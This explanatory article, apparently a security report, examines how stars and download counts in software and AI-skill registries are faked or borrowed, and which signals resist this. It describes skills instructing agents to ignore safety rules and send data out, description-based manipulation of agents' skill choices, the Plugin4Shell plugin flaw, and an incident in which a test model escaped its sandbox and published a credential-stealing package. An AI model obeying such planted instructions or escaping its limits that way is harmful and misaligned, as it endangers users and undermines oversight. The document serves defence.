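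Buying stars seems to bring little lasting attention. He and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in a repository's fake stars was associated with about 0.7% more real stars the next month, compared with 3.6% for a similar rise in real stars. From the third month on, more fake stars were associated with slightly fewer real ones. These are correlations, and could arise if careless maintainers both buy stars and neglect their projects. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared in an archive of GitHub's trending page, though the archive covers just five programming languages.

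Stars are still cheap to buy. At ten cents each, the 42,300 shown beside AIR's skill would have cost about $4,200, but AIR got them with one pull request.

### Stars borrowed through a link

A package's publisher usually supplies the address of its source code repository. Some registries and comparison sites display that repository's star count next to the package. If nobody checks that the repository belongs to the publisher, a new package can link to a famous project and appear with tens of thousands of stars. Security researchers call this starjacking.

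Starjacking is free, and a fake-star detector would not flag it because every star is real. AIR's skill was at least part of the repository whose stars it displayed, but a starjacked package may have no connection to the project. This makes the trick easy to expose, since anyone who follows the link can see whether the project names that package as its own. People choosing from a list of search results seldom have a reason to follow the link.

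Such links also complicate research. He and colleagues used them to connect 738 packages to 229 of the repositories with campaigns, but some of those packages may belong to people who had nothing to do with the repositories. No other open-source package depended on about 70% of the 738, so few seem to have gained users through the stars.

### Why downloads are not users

A download counter rises when a computer requests the files. A build server that reinstalls a package for every test can add hundreds of downloads a day for one developer, and companies that copy or scan a registry add more. Download counts can also understate use. If a company keeps its own copy of a package, a thousand employees may use it after a single download.

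Downloads can far exceed use. SecureClaw's *What would Elon do*, a page that rates the risk of skills, lists one ClawHub skill with 4,501 downloads and 3 installs.

That skill was an experiment by Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of the security firm Dvuln. In January 2026 he published "What Would Elon Do?" on the registry now called ClawHub, promising to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. O'Reilly told The Stack that he had used a script to raise its download count to over 4,000. The registry did not limit requests or check for repeat downloads by the same person. The skill reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that anyone who used the skill saw a message saying they had been harmlessly hacked.

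Chang, Narajala and Habler, writing for Cisco, describe the same skill as "functionally malware". Cisco's scanner reported nine problems, two of them critical. The skill silently sent data to a server its author controlled, and it contained instructions for the assistant to ignore its safety rules and do this without asking. In their post, which introduces the scanner, they say that the skill's rank was inflated and warn of malicious people who manufacture popularity. They do not name O'Reilly.

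Both sources say that the skill contacted an outside server without telling the user and that its rank was false, but their descriptions of what it sent differ. In the text that now accompanies the skill, *What Would Elon Do? (WED)*, O'Reilly (writing as orlyjamie, 2026) says that the original sent only an anonymous signal to count how often people ran it. Chang and colleagues don't specify the data. Even an empty request reveals a computer's internet address, so both sources may be describing the same signal.

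The skill may have sent slightly more, but the evidence is weak. *Malicious AI Agent Skills Exposed* (2026), an automated scan, describes a version under another account that sent the computer's name and the working folder, then showed them to the user as a lesson in security. That version had 14,597 downloads, more than three times as many as the original. But whoever copied the skill may have changed it, and O'Reilly has replaced the original with a version that runs nothing. Cisco was right to flag the behaviour, since a scanner cannot detect an author's motives, but the warning about malicious intentions is a poor fit for O'Reilly, who published his findings and, according to 404 Media, submitted fixes.

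Later retellings were even less accurate. Coinlive reported that the skill stole cryptocurrency keys and caused real losses, and AI Productivity reported that Cisco's researchers had written it. Neither claim matches the first-hand accounts, and Krebs on Security (2026) also attributes the ClawHub experiment to O'Reilly.

The false popularity of O'Reilly's skill may have outlasted the experiment. OpenSkillIndex's *What Would Elon Do? (WED)* shows the skill in the GitHub repository that supplies a hand-curated list of 913 skills, which agskills.dev describes as the "most popular and useful" ones. The skill was probably included because of its inflated count, though a curator may have picked it as a curiosity. The aggregator ClawKit labels the skill "Official Verified" and shows 1,287 stars, although by then the skill's own text warned readers not to trust stars. SecureClaw shows only 11 stars,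 and ClawKit's larger number most likely belongs to a repository that archives many ClawHub skills.

### When the count sets the order

By March 2026 ClawHub limited how often one user could request files and ignored repeat downloads within the hour. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw that let the company's researchers get around both checks. They added more than 20,000 false downloads to a test skill for email and calendars, which rose to first place in its category. Over the next six days the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, each time sending Silverfort the user's name and network domain. ClawHub's team fixed the flaw within a day of hearing about it.

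Silverfort sells identity security and used the post to promote a plugin that screens skills. Its figure is still better evidence of use than a download count, because every run required somebody's agent to act. However, one person could account for many runs, and Silverfort published only the total, although it had the usernames and could have counted distinct people.

Malicious skills have ranked highly too. Jason Meller of the password company 1Password, quoted by Product Hunt, found that the most downloaded skill on ClawHub at the time, a Twitter tool, led users to malware. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes a malicious skill with 7,743 downloads. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, and the attacker uploaded a renamed version the same day. It is unclear whether the downloads of either skill were genuine.

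Rotifer's blog reports that 17 of ClawHub's 50 most downloaded skills carried a "suspicious" flag, including two of the top three. However, Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub's scanners flagged nearly half of all its skills, so the flags are weak evidence that popular skills are worse than others.

Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, modelled how such a registry might order its search results. They gave each skill the score

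word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The logarithm makes each further download count for less, which keeps a skill with 300,000 downloads from dominating the ranking but gives the first few downloads the most weight. A sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills averaged 579 downloads, and the first ten add more than a third as much to the score as all 579 do. A small number of fake downloads can therefore raise a new skill's score substantially.

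The other two terms depend on what the author writes. The researchers used a program to find a short string of words that made a skill's file more similar to a chosen search when added to it. When they ranked skills by similarity alone, the altered skill reached the top three in 56% of cases, compared with about 15% by chance. It reached the top ten in 80%, a less impressive result because each skill competed with only about 20 others.

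Download counts gave some protection against this trick. The researchers altered the newest skills on ClawHub and gave the altered versions no downloads. These versions won 94% of the comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later, when the real skills had gained some downloads. This supports keeping popularity in the formula, as long as the registry can prevent attackers from faking downloads.

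### Why a plain count cannot resist fake accounts

Better filters would make all these numbers harder to fake, but there is a limit to how well a popularity score can resist manipulation. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) studied rules that score each account in a network using the accounts' ratings of one another. A rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that relabelling the accounts changes nobody's reputation (Traupman). A rule is sybilproof if nobody can improve their standing by creating fake accounts, called sybils. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric rule is sybilproof, except trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score.

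Suppose Ben, Cleo and Dev have each recommended Ana's work and nobody has recommended Eve's, so a sensible rule ranks Ana first. Eve then opens four accounts, Ana2, Ben2, Cleo2 and Dev2, and has the last three recommend Ana2. The network now contains two groups with the same pattern of recommendations. A symmetric rule, which scores accounts only by that pattern, must give Ana2 the same score as Ana, so Eve moves from last place to joint first. If the rule rewards extra recommendations, one more fake account recommending Ana2 puts her ahead.

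Eve can do this against a much more sophisticated rule, such as one that gives more weight to recommendations from well-recommended people, because she can copy whatever pattern the rule rewards.

The theorem assumes that accounts and ratings are free. In practice, an operator can also use facts that are hard to copy, such as when an account opened. Eve can't create a ten-year-old account today, though she may be able to buy one. He et al. found that about 15% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns looked fairly realistic, with code and repositories of their own. Detection therefore makes a fake reputation more expensive but doesn't rule one out.

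A rule can escape the theorem by treating accounts differently, starting from a few that someone already trusts and working outward. Suppose a hospital starts from Ben, whose work it knows. Ana gets a good score because Ben recommended her. Nobody Ben trusts, directly or through others, has recommended Ana2, so she scores zero however many fake accounts Eve adds.

If Dev carelessly recommends Eve, some trust still reaches Eve. One remedy, which Traupman attributes to Feldman and colleagues, treats trust like water in pipes and measures the maximum flow from the starting point. If Dev's recommendation can carry one unit, a component praised by a thousand of Eve's accounts can receive at most one unit, because all of it has to pass through Dev. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's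 for networks in which participants do work for one another.

This approach gives up the single public leaderboard, since a hospital and a games studio would start from different people and see different scores. A newcomer scores zero until somebody in the network vouches for them, which would hide many of the independent authors who make open collections useful. An operator who chooses one starting point for everybody becomes a curator again. The method limits fake accounts but doesn't prevent bad judgment by real users. The maintainer who merged AIR's skill was a real person in good standing, so a score that started from that maintainer would have passed trust to the skill.

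### Who reads the numbers

In a 2018 study by Hudson Borges and Marco Túlio Valente, three in four of the 791 developers surveyed said they considered a project's stars before using it or contributing to it. Hao He and colleagues review later research and conclude that practitioners often treat stars as the most important signal, even though stars correlate only moderately with actual use. These studies concern ordinary software and rely largely on what people say they do.

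There is less evidence about AI models. In 2023 Wenxin Jiang and colleagues published interviews with 12 people who reuse models from Hugging Face. The interviewees found it useful to know, among other things, where a model came from and whether others could reproduce its results. They also complained of missing information and of models that performed worse than described. When a model's page leaves out such details, users may have little to compare except like counts, and the fake Privacy Filter's machine-made likes would then have carried too much weight. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common that is.

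AI agents may be no more sceptical of rankings than people are. Silverfort asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks, and it picked the researchers' test skill, explaining that it had the highest score. The false downloads had raised that score. This was a single demonstration by a firm that wanted this result.

Descriptions can influence which skill an agent chooses even when popularity isn't a factor. Saha and colleagues took 100 real ClawHub skills and made four altered versions of each, adding only one sentence to the description. They used the sentence to exaggerate the skill's abilities, urge the agent to choose it, say that its author actively maintained it, or call it secure and trustworthy. An agent then chose between the original and one altered version for a realistic task. Each of four models, two from OpenAI and one each from Google and Alibaba, made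 2,000 such choices.

The agents chose the altered version over the original in 77.6% of trials, and every model preferred the altered versions overall. Exaggeration and direct urging worked best, but claims about maintenance and security also shifted choices, even though nothing in the skills supported them.

The test made the attack easy. The two skills did the same thing, so the extra sentence was the only difference an agent could use, and the agent lost nothing by believing it. A person choosing between two identical products might also take the one labeled "secure". Skills in a real registry would differ in publisher, history and quality, and an agent might give those more weight. The experiment didn't test whether one sentence could make an agent choose a worse skill over a better one.

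## Which signals are hard to borrow or fake?

Anyone can add the word "secure" to a skill's description, and sellers offer GitHub stars for as little as ten cents each. Other signals take more effort to fake, and package registries have used some of them for years. A signal resists laundering if it meets four conditions:

1. It covers exact content, such as one version of a file with a known hash.
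2. It names who vouches for the component, and for which property.
3. It lapses when the content changes.
4. It costs an attacker more than it costs an honest author.

A scan result can meet the first condition but fail the third, because a listing may keep showing the result after the file changes. Stars and download counts meet none of the four conditions.

The fourth condition is easy to get wrong. If ClawHub had charged $50 to open an account, the user who published 314 malicious skills would have paid about 16 cents per skill, while a hobbyist with one skill would have paid the full $50. A signal works better if it comes from something honest authors do anyway. Developers build up a ten-year record in the course of ordinary work, but an attacker has to fake one, steal one or wait ten years.

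### Verified names

A verified name identifies who controls the account or web domain behind a component, which was enough to expose the fake Privacy Filter. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026), a draft standard for helping agents find tools and skills, lists publisher identity among the signals that a search service could use. This would give agents better evidence than an author's description.

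A name covers everything its owner publishes, including the bad versions of axios, so it fails the first and third conditions. Names can also pass to new owners, as happened on Hugging Face. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* mentions earlier research on the takeover of 925 skills through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. Registries can reduce this risk by recording an account's permanent ID number as well as its name, because a stranger who claims an abandoned name gets a new number.

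### Trusted publishing and provenance attestations

A registry's signature on a file shows that a download matches what somebody uploaded. Nesbitt points out that a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. Trusted publishing and provenance attestations add evidence about where the file came from.

Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* describes trusted publishing as a policy that specifies who may publish an npm package and from where. The maintainer registers a code repository and a workflow (an automated process for building releases) with npm. When the workflow runs, it receives a signed statement of its identity from the site that hosts the code. npm compares this statement with the registered settings and, if they match, issues a short-lived credential for the upload.

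Since July 2025, npm has also generated a provenance attestation by default for packages published this way. The attestation uses the format of SLSA, a framework for describing how software is built, and names the source repository, commit and workflow. It is signed through Sigstore, a public service that links signatures to an account or workflow, so authors don't have to protect a secret key for years. PyPI's attestations follow the PEP 740 standard and record which trusted publisher uploaded each file, but they don't describe the build.

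In the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, the first batch of malicious releases came from the project's real workflow and had valid attestations. The second batch was uploaded with a stolen token and had none, which let investigators tell the two apart. A user who accepted only attested releases would have avoided the second batch but still installed the first.

The same weakness appeared in June 2026, when an attacker compromised Red Hat's npm packages. Proulx (2026), writing for the security vendor BoostSecurity, reports that the packages passed every trust check. npm's settings named an approved workflow file but accepted it from any branch (a parallel copy of the project's code), so the attacker used a temporary branch instead of the protected main one. The attestation correctly recorded the temporary branch, but nobody checked it. An installer set to accept releases only from the main branch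 could have rejected the packages.

In September, the security firm CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised npm package that also had valid provenance (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*). These cases all involved real projects that attackers had broken into. A dishonest author can get a valid attestation more easily, because a malicious package built openly from the author's own repository gets an accurate one. The fake Paperclip package reached PyPI through trusted publishing, and an attestation would not have revealed its publisher's intentions.

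### A flaw in npm's trusted publishing

In October 2026 the security vendor Bloom Security described a flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing system, which it named SlugFest. npm's settings identified a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). If the repository no longer existed, anyone who claimed its name on GitHub could publish the package without stealing a password or token (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*).

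Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages with over 10 million downloads in total. That averages fewer than 7,000 lifetime downloads each, so most were probably obscure, although an obscure package can still be a dependency of an important one. Bloom Security also reports blocking a customer's AI agent from installing one of the exposed packages.

GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom Security's report. A new trusted publishing configuration now expires unless the maintainer successfully publishes with it within 48 hours (Smith, 2026, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*). A maintainer who sets up trusted publishing but abandons the project before using it no longer leaves a permanent opening for a stranger.

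### How common is provenance?

npm introduced provenance in April 2023, PyPI's attestations became generally available in November 2024, and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, began accepting attestations that same month. Other systems are further behind. Braden (2026), in *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM*, a proposal for the package manager of Apple's Swift language, wrote on 30 November that it still supported only long-lived credentials. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 public discussions about SLSA, which found that complicated implementation and unclear communication were the main obstacles to adopting it.

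A missing attestation is weak evidence of trouble. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) says that npm can't produce provenance for packages built from private repositories. Some careful maintainers also avoid automated publishing, which leaves their packages without provenance. OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing Securely on npm* rates publishing from the maintainer's own computer, with strong two-factor login, as "Most Secure Today", partly because automated systems have more parts that can go wrong. A missing attestation is more worrying when the package normally has one, as happened with Ultralytics.

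Publishing by hand is also vulnerable, as the axios case showed. The Node.js maintainer who writes the blog Adventures in Nodeland describes a similar approach from people who sent a direct link to "review software", and says the same campaign targeted many other well-known maintainers. Neither method of publishing is safe if an attacker controls the maintainer's computer.

### Pinning, and how it failed

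If someone has reviewed one version of a component, pinning that version makes the review apply to every later installation, and a changed file should fail to install. Pinning doesn't show that the reviewed version was good.

Marketplaces for coding agents pin plugins to prevent changes after review. A reviewer approves one commit of a plugin, and the marketplace records that commit's hash. On 17 September 2026 AIR published a flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, in four of the most widely used coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned commit but never checked that the files they received matched it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

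*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) notes that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced a harmless plugin already on a user's computer without the user doing anything. AIR built working demonstrations in May and reported the flaw in June. Its headline figure of millions of affected agents counts those that were vulnerable, not those that were attacked.

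The fix is small. After downloading, the agent checks which commit it actually has and stops if this differs from the pin. Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* on 21 September that Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes, Microsoft had not yet fixed Copilot, and Google would not fix the Gemini CLI because it was retiring the tool. AIR argues that marketplaces can't fully solve the problem because the faulty step happens inside the agent. AIR sells a competing marketplace, but this part of its argument follows from the design.

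Pinning still defeats many attacks, including reclaimed model names and malicious updates. Plugin4Shell shows that the hash has to be checked against the files just before they run. A cautious team could also record a hash of every plugin file and check the files against those hashes each time an agent starts.

### Signed models

Model files can carry a publisher's signature too. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of Model Signing, a tool that hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. A user who downloads the model recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. The check fails if any file has changed, even if the only edit was to the chat template inside a GGUF file. NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its own catalog, but it is unclear how many other publishers sign theirs.

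A signature helps only if the user knows whose signature to expect. Suppose a stranger claims DentalAI's abandoned name and uploads a new model with a valid signature of their own. A program that checks only whether the model is signed will accept it, but one that checks for DentalAI's original key will reject it. Signatures also don't test the model itself, so a publisher can sign a model that has a hidden trigger phrase.

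### Reviews of one version

Mozilla developed cargo-vet, a tool for the programming language Rust. Before a project can use a dependency, cargo-vet looks for a record showing that someone has reviewed that exact version. The record names the reviewer and what they checked for. One standard, "safe-to-run", covers whether a developer can safely run the code on their own computer. Another, "safe-to-deploy", covers whether it is fit for public-facing software.

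A review doesn't cover later versions, but the reviewer can check each new version by reading only what changed. This works well for agent skills. When an attacker added three lines to a skill for making slide presentations, a comparison with the original would have exposed them, though someone reading the skill for the first time could easily have missed them.

Projects can also import one another's reviews. Google publishes its own in the same format, so a small team can use reviews it lacks the resources to repeat. This partly solves the problem of a thousand companies each reviewing the same thirty skills. An imported review still carries the reviewing organization's reputation, but it also lists what the organization checked and in which version.

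Recorded reviews depend on the reviewers, and nobody knows how carefully each one reads. A maintainer read AIR's skill and found nothing wrong, so a recorded review would have listed no problems, under the maintainer's name. A project adopting cargo-vet can also exempt its existing dependencies, which lets the team start at once but leaves that code unreviewed.

### Waiting before installing

A cooldown, the waiting period PyPI recommends, restarts with each new release. It shows only that a version has been public for a while and nobody has removed it, not that anyone has vouched for it.

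How long to wait depends on how quickly a registry's defenders work. Three days would have been more than enough to avoid the Paperclip attacker's PyPI packages, but skills.sh users would have needed to wait more than 21 days to avoid the same attacker's altered skills. A waiting period that works for PyPI may therefore be too short for a newer registry. Waiting also has no effect on an outside web page, so AIR's skill could have passed any waiting period.

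### Limiting what a component can do

A sandbox keeps a program away from most of the computer. A skill's author might declare that the skill needs one folder and one website, and the sandbox would then block everything else. Without the sandbox, the declaration does little, since a dishonest author can leave things out. Trent recommends running coding agents in sandboxes or containers, with reduced privileges and without direct access to long-lived tokens.

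A sandbox reduces how much a user needs to trust a component, though it doesn't show that the component is trustworthy. If the agents running brand-landingpage had been able to reach only Google's own sites, they could not have read AIR's replacement page or sent AIR anybody's email address. But some users would probably have approved AIR's web address when asked, since it contained the word "stitch".

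Some attacks need only permissions that the component has good reason to request. Postmark-mcp had to be able to send email, so a sandbox would have let it send hidden copies of emails too. The attack in the financial-advice skill needed only the ability to give advice.

Sandboxes can also fail. Trent describes an incident Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which a model in a cybersecurity test reached the real internet after its isolation broke. The model found a reference to a Python package that didn't exist, wrote one containing code to steal credentials, and published it on PyPI, apparently treating the real internet as part of a simulation. It got around PyPI's email and phone checks to open an account. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The incident suggests that an attacker with a capable agent may need very little effort to get past such checks.

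### An exam that authors can retake

None of these signals shows that a skill is useful, and many skills aren't. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) cites one benchmark in which carefully chosen skills raised agents' average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and another in which 92 of 98 skills had no significant effect. The paper proposes an exam that a registry could require before listing a skill.

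The registry first logs the skill's hash. The examiner then commits to the rules and to a secret number. The exam tasks are derived from that secret and a public random number generated afterwards, so the skill's author can't prepare the answers and the examiner can't pick favourable tasks. An agent attempts each task twice, once with the skill and once without it, and a program marks the results.

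The examiner keeps a running score, which starts at 1. In a simplified version, the examiner multiplies the score after each task by

1 + *sD*

Here *D* is 1 if the agent passed only with the skill, −1 if it passed only without it, and 0 if the two results were the same. The stake, *s*, is between 0 and 1. With a stake of 0.5, each win multiplies the score by 1.5 and each loss halves it. A useless skill wins and loses equally often, so its score doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight straight wins would take the score to 25.6. The real exam spreads the starting score over many stakes because nobody knows beforehand how much a skill will help.

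The guarantee covers the whole run, so the examiner can check the score after every task and stop as soon as it reaches the pass mark. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow this. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, repeating a standard 5% test after every task admitted 20.0% to 34.5% of useless skills.

Retakes create another problem, because an author who submitted a useless skill 20 times would get it through 42.4% of the time, even if each exam was sound. Chettupalli and Dingari divide the 5% allowance among all the attempts. The first gets about 2.2%, the second 0.7%, and later ones progressively less, so the total never exceeds 5%. The pass mark therefore rises from about 46 on the first attempt to 139 on the second and 1,820 on the tenth. In simulations, this cut a useless skill's chance of passing within 20 attempts to 2.4%.

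Honest authors pay less for this than the pass marks suggest, because a helpful skill's score grows exponentially. The number of tasks it needs is roughly

ln(pass mark) / *K*

where *K* measures how much evidence each task provides. For the median helpful skill in one benchmark, *K* is about 0.061. Such a skill needs at least 63 tasks on its first attempt, 81 on its second and 123 on its tenth. The pass mark is 40 times higher on the tenth attempt, but the exam is only about twice as long. Once a registry has run about 50 exams, a separate rule that limits mistakes across the whole collection is almost always the stricter of the two, so protection against retakes adds almost nothing to the cost.

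### What the exam can't certify

Current benchmarks are too small for this exam. In one, each skill had ten paired results, and none of the 392 combinations of skill and agent passed. Another had 18 results for each of 87 skills. A one-off analysis certified 21 of those skills, but the sequential rules admitted only 2.4 on average. Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that the median helpful skill needs 56 tasks, or 135 with protection across the whole collection. Automatic task generators could supply that many, but they suit subjects with checkable answers. Generating 135 graded tasks in graphic design would be harder.

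The live tests were cheap and mostly encouraging. With Claude Haiku 5.5, two helpful skills passed the exam after 28 and 52 tasks. Skills with wrong instructions failed, as did one that carried a table of leaked answers, which didn't help because the exam used new tasks. All three published skills in another set of tests also passed. However, Chettupalli and Dingari designed those task families themselves. When they used Google DeepMind's collection of mathematics problems, none of the three published maths skills helped, and all three failed the exam.

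The exam admitted a placebo, a text of general advice about news writing that contained none of the rules being tested. This was correct, though it looked like a mistake, because the placebo did raise the pass rate. It may have reminded the models of newspaper conventions they already knew. The exam tested only whether a text helps, so it did not show why the placebo worked.

A passing score is also no evidence that a skill is safe. Chettupalli and Dingari scanned 87 skills and found no meaningful relation between how risky a skill looked and how much it helped. Some attackers have good reason to make their skills work well. The TrojanPony skills, which worked like the originals, could have earned a passing score.

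The protection against retakes also depends on the registry recognizing a returning author. If one author submitted a useless skill from each of 20 new accounts and the registry relied on the retake rule alone, the chance that at least one got through could be as high as 36%. The collection-wide rule would lower this chance, but an author who can easily open new accounts would still avoid the rising pass marks.

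### The signals side by side

| Signal | Covers exact content? | Who vouches for what? | Lapses after a change? | Costs an attacker more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified name | No, it covers everything under the name | The registry, for control of the name | No | Somewhat, unless the name is easy to steal or reclaim |
| Provenance attestation | Yes | The build or publishing system, for origin | Yes | Yes for impersonation, no for the attacker's own package |
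| Pinning | Yes, if the installer checks the hash | Nobody | Yes, the new file should fail | Yes for a swap after review |
| Signed model | Yes | The signer, for authorship | Yes | Yes for impersonation, no for the attacker's own model |
| Recorded review of a version | Yes | A named reviewer, for a stated standard | Yes | Yes, the attacker has to fool a reader |
| Waiting period | One release | Nobody | The clock restarts | A little, since defenders get more time |
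| Sandbox | No, it applies to whatever runs | Nobody | No, the limits stay in place | It reduces what an attack can gain |
| Exam with limited retakes | Yes | The examiner, for usefulness | Yes | Yes for useless skills, no for useful malicious ones |

A recorded review comes closest to meeting all four conditions. But every "yes" in the first column applies only to the component's own files, so a change to an outside page, like AIR's, would not affect any of these signals.

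### Deciding about one skill

Suppose Maya, who runs the office of a small charity, wants a skill that turns a spreadsheet of donations into thank-you letters. She finds one in a marketplace. The listing shows 12,000 stars, a scanner's "Pass" and a check mark beside the publisher's name. Many real listings look similar.

A user checking a skill ignores its stars because they belong to a repository with 90 other skills. The check mark means the publisher controls a particular web domain. She visits the site and finds a consultancy that links to the same repository. She now knows who made the skill, but not whether it is safe.

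The "Pass" is nine days old, and the publisher updated the skill four days ago, so the scan covered a different version. Maya compares the two versions and finds that only two lines changed. One of them makes the agent fetch a letter template from an outside website. The template looks harmless, but its owner could replace it at any time. She saves a copy in the skill's folder, changes the line to point to that copy, and turns off automatic updates.

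Next she considers what the skill needs to do, which is read one spreadsheet and write letters to one folder. It doesn't need to send email or visit websites, so she runs it in a sandbox that allows only that file access and the agent's connection to its own model provider.

She then makes up ten donors and has the agent write their letters with and without the skill. If the letters are equally good, she has no reason to install the skill. Ten trials would reveal a large difference but could easily miss a small one.

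Finally, she weighs the risk. Suppose 2% of skills in the marketplace are malicious and a leaked donor list would cost the charity $20,000. She can infer little about the new version from the old scan, so she uses the full 2%, which gives an expected loss of $400. The skill would save about $300 worth of work a year, so it isn't worth installing with ordinary permissions. If the sandbox would stop nine out of ten thefts, the expected loss falls to $40, and the skill is worth using. If a later version requests internet access, she will have to recalculate.
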